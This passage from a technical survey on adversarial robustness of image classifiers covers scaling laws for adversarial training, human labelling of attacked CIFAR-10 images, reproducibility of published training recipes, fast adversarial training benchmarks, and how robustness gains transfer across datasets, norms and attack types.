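$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and F their FID. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third remains however large they both become, and only better images can reduce it.

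Their most robust network, a WRN-94-16, has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, so the predicted loss is 0.695. A second fit converts loss into accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

This gives a predicted accuracy of 73.6% under a 40-step PGD attack, which usually leaves accuracy about a point higher than AutoAttack does. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, so the prediction was about a point too low. Rounding in the published constants could explain the gap, as could the real images that made up an eighth of the training data.

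Most of the predicted loss comes from the third term, which limits what more compute can do. The same constants give these predictions:

| Change from the WRN-94-16 run | Predicted accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| None | 73.6% |
| Twice the parameters | 74.3% |
| Twice the images | 74.5% |
| Twice of both, with four times the compute | 75.2% |
| Perfect images (FID of 0) | 78.0% |
| Unlimited parameters and images, FID of 1.65 | 83.7% |
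| Unlimited parameters and images, FID of 0 | 89.8% |

According to the formula, a perfect generator would add almost three times as much as quadrupling the compute. But no run used images with an FID below 1.65, and comparisons between generators have shown that FID does not reliably predict how useful a generator is for training.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between network size and dataset size. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with about 6 × N × D for a language model. The multiplier is larger because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, and the ten attack steps multiply the work again. With good images, the best network and dataset sizes both grow roughly with the square root of compute. For 100 times the compute, the formula gives a network about nine times as large and about 11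 times as many images. With the worst images, a simpler fit gives a network 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as many images, since more poor images add little.

By this standard, the earlier record holder, the WRN-70-16 with 50 million generated images, was too large for its training run. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a WRN-82-8, which has less than a third as many parameters (79 million), on more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.9 points more than the WRN-70-16. The better division of compute may not explain the whole gain, because the new run also had more distinct images, some from better generators. At equal image quality, the formula predicts a gain of only a few tenths of a point.

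The WRN-94-16 run used about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly seven times as many as the WRN-70-16 run. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data. 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024 would need about 3,000 years to perform that many. They conclude that progress requires more efficient training and better architectures. The estimate applies to WideResNets trained with one recipe on one dataset, and the result for ViT-L/2 suggests that a different architecture can already do somewhat better.

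Developers can also use more compute when a model answers, rather than when it trains. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that this can make models more robust to attacks that include images, provided the models' training lets them benefit from the extra compute.

### Images that no longer fit their label

The predicted limit of about 90% implies that some errors would remain even with unlimited data and parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that one reason was that some attacked images no longer show what their label describes. They collected the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had caused the WRN-94-16 to misclassify. Three people labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

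On average, people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, roughly 25 points lower than on the clean versions. GPT-4 got 44% right. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the formula's limit.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the 727 invalid images, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had made, say, a horse look like a dog. The rest were mostly too unclear to recognise.

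The study had only three participants, all from the research team. They saw images designed to fool a network rather than people, so the 90% figure doesn't measure worst-case human robustness. Some of their errors had nothing to do with the attack, since they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions. These were probably difficult pictures.

The close match between the two limits may be partly luck. A second version of the scaling formula has a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which corresponds to a limit of about 87%. Both versions also extrapolate far beyond the actual runs.

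Even so, the study explains part of the WRN-94-16's shortfall. Invalid images account for 7.3 of the 26.3 points between its accuracy and a perfect score. On the valid images alone, the network's accuracy is 79.49%, about 17 points below the estimated 96.46% for people.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the test. This is harder than deleting a fixed list because AutoAttack perturbs images differently for each network. An image that becomes unrecognisable in an attack on one network may stay clear in an attack on another, so a fair ranking might need new human labels for every entry. Training attacks can cause the same problem. In one example, the ten-step attack used in training altered a horse so much that it could pass for a dog, but the label was still "horse".

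## What happens when other teams rerun the recipes

In most cases so far, the team that proposed a method also trained the networks that support it. When a second team confirms the result, it may have done any of these:

- **Re-attacking:** it downloaded the trained weights and attacked them again. This checks the measurement but not the training.
- **Rerunning:** it trained a new network with the released code and settings, which also shows whether the original was a lucky run.
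- **Rebuilding:** it wrote new code from the paper's description, which also shows whether the description is complete.

RobustBench re-attacks models but doesn't retrain them. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on weights that the entrants supply. Gowal and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 66.10% for their largest network from 2021, and RobustBench lists 66.11%. The two figures would agree just as well if the training had depended on an undocumented setting or an unusually good random seed. Re-attacks by other researchers, such as those in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, also leave the training untested.

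### 320 networks from one pipeline

Debenedetti and colleagues made the most extensive attempt at rebuilding. They wrote their own training pipeline on top of timm, a public library of image models, and trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, using more than 10,000 GPU-hours. They varied six factors:

| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Network | WRN-28-10, WRN-34-10, WRN-34-20, WRN-70-16 |
| Loss | Standard adversarial training, TRADES |
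| Activation function | ReLU, GELU (a smooth function similar to SiLU) |
| Attack steps in training | 1, 2, 5, 7, 10 |
| Schedule | 100 epochs without weight averaging, 400 epochs with it |
| Extra data | None, one million generated images |

These options allow 4 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 320 combinations, which matches one run for each.

Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 70% of the networks to find out which factors matter. The model combines 50 small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It closely predicted the AutoAttack accuracy of the other 30%, relying most on the generated data, the loss and the number of parameters. Robust accuracy varied widely with the loss and schedule among networks trained without generated images. Those choices mattered less, and network size mattered more, when generated images were used. This is consistent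 with the results for adversarial weight perturbation and the IKL loss, which also give smaller gains when there is extra data.

Because the split was random, most held-out networks differed in only one factor from a network in the fitted set, which made the prediction task easier than it sounds. The schedule factor also combines weight averaging with four times as many epochs, so the study can't separate their effects.

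### The missing 3.7 points

One of the 320 combinations was a WRN-70-16 trained with TRADES and ten attack steps for 400 epochs, with weight averaging and a million generated images. It was meant to match the 2021 recipe of Gowal and colleagues, who reported 63.58% robust accuracy, but it reached 59.92%. Even the best of the 320 networks reached only 60.14%.

Random seeds are very unlikely to explain a gap of 3.66 points, because ten networks that Gowal and colleagues trained without generated images had a standard deviation of 0.39 points. The generated images can't explain it either, because Debenedetti and colleagues used the set that Gowal's team had released.

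Debenedetti and colleagues compared their pipeline with the papers and the released code, and double-checked the architectures and settings. They also followed advice from Rahul Rade, who had published a PyTorch implementation of the team's 2020 recipe. Rade suggested, among other things, that the training code should not update batch normalisation's stored averages while it computes the attack, since unfinished adversarial images would then influence them. None of this closed the gap. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that the methods may be brittle, meaning they depend on small details of the training setup, but conceded that an exact reproduction might still be possible.

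One known difference is that the rebuilt network used the GELU activation function, while Gowal and colleagues used SiLU. This probably accounts for little of the gap, because replacing ReLU with SiLU gained only 0.6 points in the 2020 experiments.

Results from other groups suggest that the recipe is less brittle than this rebuild implies. Wang and colleagues list a 2022 network by a group led by Tianyu Pang that reached 63.74% with the same architecture, number of generated images and number of epochs, but a somewhat different loss. Sehwag and colleagues had reached 60.6%, more than any of the 320 networks, with a much smaller network, a WRN-34-10.

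Wang and colleagues also trained with Rade's code. Their WRN-28-10 slightly beat the published result for that architecture when they used generated images of about the same quality as the 2021 ones. The missing points therefore most likely come from a difference in the rebuilt pipeline. The team could not find that difference, even though three of its members also worked on RobustBench and had the original code to compare with, so the episode still suggests that recipes are hard to rebuild.

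### A power law with an exponent of 0.01

Debenedetti and colleagues also used the 320 networks to estimate how much robustness extra compute buys. They divided the range of training compute into 19 bins, took the most robust network in each, and fitted a power law:

$$\text{accuracy}=C\times F^{\alpha},\qquad C=50.86,\quad \alpha=0.01$$

Here F is the number of operations used in training. The fit explains 76% of the variation (R² = 0.76). Doubling the compute multiplies accuracy by 2^0.01, or about 1.007, which raises 60% to about 60.4%. Ten times the compute raises it to 61.4%, and a hundred times to 62.8%. Carbon emissions grow with an exponent of 0.95, so doubling the compute raises them by about 93%. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that scaling compute is neither an effective nor an efficient way to make networks robust.

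The exponent is uncertain. An exponent that rounds to 0.01 could be between 0.005 and 0.015, so doubling compute would give an accuracy between 60.2% and 60.6%. The fitted accuracy rises by less than three points across the study's range of compute, about two orders of magnitude, so a few lucky runs could change the slope noticeably.

More seriously, they fitted the law to networks that fell short of the published level. If the unknown difference in the pipeline hurts large networks more than small ones, the exponent is too low. The original results show some sign of this. Gowal and colleagues' robust accuracy rose from 60.73% for the WRN-28-10 to 63.58% for the WRN-70-16, which needs about 7.4 times as much compute per image. This implies an exponent of about 0.023. Wang and colleagues' results for the corresponding networks, 63.35% and 65.54%, imply 0.017. Two points are a weak basis for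 a power law, and even with an exponent of 0.023, doubling the compute would raise 60% only to about 61%. The main conclusion therefore holds, although the exact exponent may be wrong.

The law also describes a fixed set of techniques. The 65.54% network matched the rebuilt 59.92% network in size, number of epochs and number of generated images. A working pipeline and better images closed a gap that, under the law, would have taken almost 8,000 times the compute. The 2024 scaling laws allow for this by including image quality.

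### The diffusion-data recipe in other hands

The 2023 recipe of Wang and colleagues has a better record. At least five groups have trained networks with modified versions of it. The table compares their AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 with the original results.

| Group | Main change | Original | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Song and colleagues | Different optimiser, WRN-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.42% |
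| Cui and colleagues | IKL loss, WRN-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.75% |
| Huang and colleagues | Alignment with diffusion features, WRN-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| Peng and colleagues | Redesigned WRN-70-16 | 70.69% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Smaller network, more images, same compute | 70.69% | 71.59% |

None of these groups reran the recipe exactly, either for the 70.69% network or for the smaller one. Wu, Song and colleagues came closest, training the smaller network with only the optimiser changed. Huang and colleagues trained their own networks with the original settings and the released images, but did not retrain the baseline. Bartoldson and colleagues kept the attack, the loss and the weight averaging, but generated their own images and searched for their own batch sizes and learning rates.

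All five results are slightly above the original. If only its inventors could get the recipe to work, other groups would probably have scored several points lower. The comparison is biased, though, because a team whose modification lowered the score would have had little reason to publish it.

Baselines are more informative here, since researchers have little incentive to make them high. With a million generated images, Peng and colleagues' baselines were 1.7 points (WRN-28-10) and 0.5 points (WRN-70-16) below the figures Wang and colleagues reported. Different training settings may explain this, but 1.7 points is larger than many of the gains researchers have reported on top of this recipe.

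The groups also shared code and images, so a flaw in either could affect several groups' results. Bartoldson and colleagues provide the best evidence that the results don't depend on one image set. They used three generators, and one of their networks reached 71.7% after training on generated images alone.

### Fast adversarial training in one codebase

Fast adversarial training reduces the computation needed for the usual multi-step attack, for example by replacing it with a single step. Its main danger is catastrophic overfitting, a collapse in robustness that one-step training can cause. Researchers have proposed many remedies, usually with different training settings.

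Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, rebuilt 19 fast methods in a single codebase. For CIFAR-10 they trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with each method, using the same optimiser, weight decay and label smoothing throughout. They set aside 1,000 training images to choose the checkpoint and repeated every experiment with three seeds. The fast methods all used weight averaging, while standard adversarial training appears both with and without it. These are some of the results, with standard deviations:

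| Method | Main idea | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Multi-step PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 116 min |
| The same, with weight averaging | Multi-step PGD | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 min |
| NuAT | Penalise changes in the predictions | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 49 min |
| LIET | Remove label information from the attack | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 43 min |
| FGSM-PGI | Start from earlier perturbations | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 44 min |
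| N-FGSM | Start from stronger random noise | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 32 min |
| FGSM-RS | Start from a random point | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 32 min |
| ELLE | Keep the loss close to linear | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 49 min |

Fifteen of the 19 fast methods scored higher than standard adversarial training without weight averaging, one of them by only 0.01 points, but none beat it with weight averaging. A paper that averaged the weights only for its own method could therefore report a gain of more than five points, even though standard adversarial training would score slightly higher if its weights were averaged too. The baseline without averaging also looks weak, since Pang, Yang and colleagues had reached 48.51% with standard adversarial training on a ResNet-18. The best fast methods do reach nearly the same robustness as standard adversarial training in about 40% of the time.

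The ranking partly depends on the dataset. NuAT, the best fast method on CIFAR-10, fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where standard multi-step training with weight averaging reached 26.90%. LIET came within 0.3 points of the multi-step method there and was ahead of it by 0.11 points on Tiny ImageNet. That lead is smaller than the variation between runs, so a tie is the safer reading, although Pan and Yao, whose group developed LIET, describe it as surpassing the multi-step method.

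The comparison is fair in that every method uses the same settings, but some methods may need different ones. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) report in *SORA* that several fast methods need extensive tuning for each dataset and network to avoid catastrophic overfitting. NuAT's poor results on the harder datasets might therefore reflect a lack of tuning. But tuning a method for every new task uses up much of the time it is supposed to save.

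ELLE's results show how misleading a single run can be. If two of its three runs had about the same accuracy, the mean and standard deviation imply that they scored about 47% and the third about 3%. A team that trained once would then have had a two-in-three chance of seeing only the good result. The usual check during training, accuracy under ten-step PGD, might not have exposed the bad run. Pan and Yao used it to choose checkpoints, and its standard deviation was only 3.46 points. Some TRADES runs mask gradients in a similar way.

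Teymourian and colleagues attribute these collapses to training with a fixed perturbation size, which teaches the network to resist perturbations of that size in the attack's usual direction but leaves it vulnerable to smaller ones. As a warning signal, they propose the cosine similarity between the loss gradients before and after the attack step, which stays high while the loss surface is nearly flat or evenly sloped. In one run, the similarity began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under one-step and multi-step attacks visibly separated. Training already computes nearly everything needed for this signal, so a team could record it for every run with little extra computation and report which runs failed.

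### The price of a second run

Repeated runs are rare mainly because adversarial training takes so much compute. Bartoldson and colleagues measure this compute in forward passes, where one pass runs an image through the network once. An ordinary training update takes about three forward passes per image. With TRADES and a ten-step attack, finding the perturbation takes about 21 and the update another six, for a total of 27.

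Debenedetti and colleagues report that one of their large networks took more than 16 days to train on four V100 processors, or over 1,500 GPU-hours. They gave this as a reason for not repeating runs, and listed the lack of confidence intervals and the use of one small, low-resolution dataset among the study's limitations. Huang and colleagues needed about two minutes per epoch on four H100s, so a run of 2,400 epochs takes about 320 GPU-hours. Three new baseline runs would have added about 960 GPU-hours to a project that used roughly 6,000.

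How many runs a comparison needs depends on how much the results vary. If the standard deviation between runs is s and each recipe gets n runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Gowal and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.39 points between runs trained without generated images. At that level of variation, the difference between two recipes run once each has a standard error of 0.55 points, so a gain below about 1.1 points could easily be chance. Running each recipe five times lowers that threshold to about half a point. Many of the gains reported for new losses and activation functions are between half a point and 1.1 points.

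Networks trained on generated images seem to vary less between runs. Wang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.12 points across five runs, small enough that a gain of about 0.35 points would be detectable even with single runs. But they measured this in one of their least compute-intensive settings, with a million images and 400 epochs, and said they did not have the compute to do the same for every experiment. Training their 70.69% network five times would take about 13,000 processor-hours. The 70.69%, 71.07% and 73.71% results at the top of the CIFAR-10 list each come from a single trained network.

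## Whether gains carry over to other datasets and other attacks

The record results come from one small dataset, CIFAR-10, and one kind of attack, ℓ∞ perturbations. A method's lead over the baseline may vanish when researchers train on different images, and a network that resists ℓ∞ perturbations may not resist other changes to an image.

Gains from diffusion alignment have carried over best so far, both to other datasets and to other attacks. TRADES usually still outperforms standard adversarial training. Rankings of architectures and advice about training settings are much less stable, and some small gains under ℓ∞ attacks come with losses under ℓ2 attacks.

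### Gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Researchers have tested four of the methods covered earlier on more than one of these datasets. The table gives the gains in robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, in percentage points. The attack was PGD for weight perturbation and AutoAttack for the other three.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images, 2021 recipe | 6.29 | 2.48 | 0.18 to 0.86 |
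| Adversarial weight perturbation | 2.60 | 3.49 | – |
| Redesigned convolutional networks | 0.31 to 3.51 | – | 6.94 to 9.18 |
| Diffusion alignment, with generated images | 0.55 to 1.27 | 0.55 to 0.91 | 0.65 to 2.08 |

Robustness improved in every case, but the size of a gain on CIFAR-10 is a poor predictor of its size on other datasets. Generated images helped most on CIFAR-10 and least on ImageNet, while the redesigned networks gained far more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

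The ranking of two methods can also reverse between datasets. When Huang, Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-12 with several losses, TRADES beat MART by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, but MART won by 2.1 points on CIFAR-100. TRADES's lead over standard adversarial training shrank from 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 to 0.4 on CIFAR-100. These results are consistent with *THAT*, which argues that TRADES works poorly when there are many classes.

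### How pre-training and augmentation change the ranking

On ImageNet, developers can start from networks others have already trained on ordinary images. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) tested how much this matters in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They compared ViT-S, a small vision transformer, with ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network of similar size, both with a modified first stage described below.

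They used standard adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and changed the procedure one step at a time. At first, the networks started from random weights and saw only randomly cropped images. Then they started from networks with good clean accuracy on ImageNet. The next step added heavy augmentation, which blends images and randomly distorts or erases parts of them. The last step extended training from 50 to 300 epochs. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack, with an ℓ2 budget of 2:

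| Training | ConvNeXt-T, ℓ∞ | ViT-S, ℓ∞ | ConvNeXt-T, ℓ2 | ViT-S, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, cropping only | 37.6% | 34.4% | 40.2% | 39.2% |
| With pre-training | 42.2% | 44.3% | 42.4% | 47.1% |
| With heavy augmentation as well | 47.5% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 47.1% |
| For 300 epochs | 49.5% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 50.4% |

Under ℓ∞ attacks, ConvNeXt-T led by 3.2 points, fell 2.1 points behind after pre-training, and led by 3.5 points after the team added heavy augmentation. The results after pre-training alone would have suggested that transformers are more robust. The final lead of 1.4 points is less certain, because each score comes from 5,000 images and has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

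The benefit of augmentation also depends on pre-training. Earlier teams had found that heavy augmentation harmed the adversarial training of such networks or made it fail. Singh and colleagues also couldn't train a ConvNeXt with it from random weights. After pre-training, heavy augmentation added about five points to ConvNeXt-T. Pre-training used only ImageNet's training images, and starting from a network trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K gave no further benefit.

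Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested 55 ImageNet networks and also varied the training settings. Their main test network, the transformer Swin-S, had 48.7% robust accuracy without extra training techniques. Random distortions added 1.0 point and mixup another 5.2, although mixup had added at most about a point on CIFAR-10. Label smoothing then added 0.5 points and weight averaging 0.2.

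The clearest difference from CIFAR-10 was in the effect of weight decay. Pang, Yang and colleagues gained 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 by raising it, but on ImageNet Swin-S was most robust without any. Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 lowered its accuracy from 55.4% to 53.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that strong augmentation already prevents overfitting, so weight decay only limits what the network can learn. They tested on 1,000 images, so the drop is 17 images and the gain from weight averaging is two. Singh and colleagues also saw little or no effect from weight averaging, and none from moderate changes to weight decay or label smoothing. Settings that changed the outcome of many comparisons on CIFAR-10 therefore seem to matter much less for these networks on ImageNet.

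The two teams report different gains from pre-training. Singh and colleagues gained 4.5 to 9.9 points, while Liu and colleagues reached 57.3% with a Swin-B trained from random weights and 57.4% with one pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Training length probably explains much of the difference. Singh and colleagues made their comparison after 50 epochs, while the pretrained Swin-B needed about 100 epochs to match the full run from random weights. Pre-training may therefore mainly save time, although it also makes heavy augmentation possible for some networks.

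Poorly chosen starting weights can leave a network less robust even after training. When Liu and colleagues started a ViT-B from the weights of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, its robust accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 49.7% from random weights.

The gap between architectures also varied with the training recipe. Liu and colleagues found ConvNeXt-B 7.1 points more robust than ViT-B. Singh and colleagues reduced the gap to 1.5 points with pre-training and a modified first stage. Claims that convolutional networks are more robust than transformers, or the reverse, are therefore hard to interpret without the training recipe.

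Singh and colleagues also trained their ImageNet networks further on smaller datasets, with a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, their ConvNeXt-T was 4.6 points more robust than XCiT-S, a transformer from an earlier study. After this fine-tuning, it led in robustness by 3.0 points on Flowers-102 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100, but was 0.2 points behind on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was still 5.0 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 higher on CIFAR-10, so part of its advantage carried over.

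### Resistance to norms absent from training

The perturbation budgets used on ImageNet show why robustness to attacks limited in one norm carries over only partly to attacks limited in another. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 perturbation of length 2 evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 image changes each value by only about 1.3/255, well within an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Changing 100 values by 51/255 each gives the same ℓ2 length, but each change is almost 13 times the ℓ∞ limit.

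Singh and colleagues changed the first stage of ConvNeXt, and the gains were much larger against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks than the ℓ∞ score alone would suggest. ConvNeXt normally starts by cutting the image into separate patches of 4 × 4 pixels. They replaced this step with two small convolutional layers that process overlapping areas and reduce the resolution gradually. After 300 epochs, the change had raised ConvNeXt-T's ℓ∞ accuracy from 48.6% to 49.5%, its ℓ2 accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4%, and its ℓ1 accuracy, with a budget of 75, from 14.9% to 24.5%.

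Singh and colleagues couldn't explain the effect, and it was weaker in larger networks. The convolutional first stage raised ConvNeXt-B's ℓ2 accuracy by 1.5 points but lowered ViT-B's ℓ1 accuracy by 1.9 points. It also changed how heavy augmentation affected ConvNeXt-T. With the ordinary first stage, augmentation raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 4.3 points. With the convolutional first stage, it raised both by more than five points.

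The robustness ranking of two networks can change with the attack budget, even when the norm stays the same. Liu and colleagues compared a ResNet-152 trained with a budget of 4/255 to a ResNet-152 with feature denoising trained with 16/255. The denoising network was less robust at 4/255 (41.0% versus 46.7%) but more robust at 8/255.

### Gains under ℓ∞ that become losses under ℓ2

Huang and colleagues tested many CIFAR-10 networks against both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, though all had been trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations. The table gives the percentage-point change in AutoAttack accuracy with each method, at budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2.

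| Change | Network | Generated images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKL loss | WRN-34-10 | none | +1.88 | −0.42 |
| IKL loss | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | +0.44 | −0.64 |
| Redesign by Peng and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | +0.38 | −1.07 |
| 800 epochs instead of 400 | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | +0.61 | +0.02 |
| Diffusion alignment | WRN-34-10 | none | +2.44 | +3.82 |
| Diffusion alignment | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | +0.74 | +2.49 |
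| Diffusion alignment | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | +0.55 | +1.52 |
| Diffusion alignment | ViT-B/2 | 20 million | +1.27 | +2.44 |
| Diffusion alignment | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | +0.72 | +1.68 |

Under ℓ2 attacks, the redesigned network labelled 107 fewer test images correctly than the original. This loss is better established than its gain of 38 images under ℓ∞ attacks, though both come from single training runs. The losses with IKL are small enough to be chance, but IKL shows no sign of improving ℓ2 robustness. Diffusion alignment improved ℓ2 robustness in all five comparisons, each time by more than it improved ℓ∞ robustness. Across three runs, the standard deviation of an aligned network's ℓ2 accuracy was at most 0.44 points, far less than any of these gains.

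In all four ImageNet comparisons, alignment also added 2.2 to 5.1 points under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2. On this evidence, it improves robustness more broadly than the other methods in the table, although the figures all come from the group that proposed it.

Larger networks and more generated images don't always help against ℓ2 attacks. The WRN-70-16 trained against ℓ∞ perturbations with 50 million images was 3.4 points more robust under ℓ∞ than the WRN-28-10 trained the same way with 20 million, but its ℓ2 accuracy was 0.5 points lower, at 69.78%. Three years earlier, in 2020, Gowal and colleagues had reached 74.50% with a network of the same size that they trained against ℓ2 perturbations without extra images.

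On ImageNet, four million generated images raised a ViT-B/16's ℓ∞ accuracy by 3.3 points but lowered its ℓ2 accuracy from 53.26% to 50.75%. These are averages over three runs, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The same images improved ConvNeXt-B's accuracy under both norms. Adding alignment to the ViT-B/16 raised its ℓ2 accuracy to 55.81%.

Transformers seem to be more robust than convolutional networks under norms they weren't trained on, at least on ImageNet. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues with generated images, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B were within about half a point of each other under ℓ∞, but the transformer was 7.2 points ahead under ℓ2. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in their longest two-step runs, where ConvNeXt-B led by 1.5 points under ℓ∞ but ViT-B led by 7.2 points under ℓ2 and 8.7 under ℓ1.

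### Many attacks at once

Attackers don't have to limit themselves to changes bounded by a norm. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Besides ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, the attacks included shifting colours, moving pixels slightly and altering the data in JPEG compression. None of the networks had been trained on all nine types.

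Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues compared each network with a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained on the attack in question:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy of the network under the attack}}{\text{accuracy of the specialist under the attack}}$$

If a network has 30% accuracy against an attack and the specialist has 60%, the network scores 50. The benchmark ranks networks by their average score over all 180 attacks and, separately, by their lowest score.

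The best average was 67.8, but each of the 16 networks had some attack under which it labelled at most 3.3% of images correctly. A program that always answered "cat" would be right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images under any attack. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest. No network averaged more than 38.5 on elastic distortions, which stretch and squeeze parts of the image.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether common ways of improving ℓ∞ robustness help here. Training with a million generated images barely changed a ResNet-18's worst-case score but raised its average score to 69.1, higher than any on the leaderboard, though they used weaker ℓp attacks for this experiment. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, mainly because of elastic distortions. The two smaller ResNets generally scored higher than the two larger ones. The networks in these experiments were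 trained using a measure of visual similarity instead of an ℓp norm, but they report that larger networks didn't always help with ℓp training either.

### Training for several norms

The direct remedy is to include several norms in training. For each image, the trainer can compute one attack per norm and train on whichever raises the loss most:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ \max_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon_p} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

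This takes roughly three times as many attack steps as training for one norm, and the network has to resist a larger set of perturbations. Singh and colleagues note that training for several norms gives lower accuracy on each than training for that norm alone.

The network with the best average in MultiRobustBench used a related method by Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), who trained a WRN-28-10 with budgets for all three norms. Adding unlabelled images to the training data raised its score from 63.5 to 67.8 and its clean accuracy from 81.5% to 88.9%. A WRN-28-10 trained only against ℓ2 perturbations, but with a million generated images, scored 65.4 and had 91.8% clean accuracy. In these comparisons, extra images mattered at least as much as training against more norms.

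Adding norms to training doesn't solve the worst-case problem, because the attacker can always choose a change that those norms don't cover. Talluri describes a 2025 method, continual robust training, that adds new attacks over time and uses a penalty on the logits to preserve resistance to earlier ones. It gives no guarantee against types of attack left out of training.

### Visible changes

Robustness gains against large, visible changes can also fail to carry over. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, covered photographs with partly transparent geometric patterns. In a ten-class task, six people still recognised over 93% of the images at every opacity tested. The team then fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks for three epochs with patterns on half of the training images. The networks became robust to patterns with new shapes,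 but not to patterns in new colours.

Adversarial training can also make a network less accurate on unusual, unattacked photographs. Liu and colleagues compared an ordinarily trained ConvNeXt-B with an adversarially trained one. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 26.3% to 16.5% on ObjectNet, which shows objects from odd angles and against random backgrounds, and from 36.6% to 12.2% on a collection of difficult natural photographs. Accuracy rose from 51.3% to 56.8% on drawings and other artistic versions of the ImageNet classes. They think adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape, which helps with changes of style but not of viewpoint.

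### Fine-tuning 40 networks on six small datasets

Many developers have only a few thousand images and start from a network that someone else has trained. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers this situation with the largest experiment on robust fine-tuning so far. The team behind it took 40 pretrained networks and adapted them to six datasets of objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite images, with between 1,020 and 6,922 training images each. They used two losses, standard adversarial training and TRADES, and three protocols:

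- updating all the weights for 50 epochs
- updating all the weights for 5 epochs
- training only a new final layer for 50 epochs

This makes 40 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 1,440 fine-tuned classifiers. The team tested each on clean images, on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and on common corruptions such as blur and snow, giving 7,200 measurements. All the classifiers were fine-tuned against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, so only the 4,320 measurements on ℓ2 attacks, ℓ1 attacks and corruptions involve changes that were not part of fine-tuning.

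The team ranked the 80 combinations of network and loss on each dataset and test. In each ranking, a combination earns a point for every other combination it beats, so the maximum total score over all 30 rankings is 2,370.

**When TRADES wins.** After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, TRADES earned more points than standard adversarial training for 31 of the 40 networks. Its advantage grew with size:

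| Size | Parameters | Networks | TRADES ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5–10 million | 7 | 3 |
| Medium | 25–30 million | 14 | 11 |
| Large | 80–90 million | 19 | 17 |

The paper also reports that TRADES helps convolutional networks and hybrids of convolution and attention most, while it performs about as well as standard adversarial training for pure transformers. The individual results suggest that the benefit doesn't extend to all convolutional networks. TRADES was better for all 11 ConvNeXt networks, but standard adversarial training was better for both ResNet-50 networks and for three small convolutional ones. All the large convolutional networks were ConvNeXts, so the apparent effect of size may partly be an effect of design.

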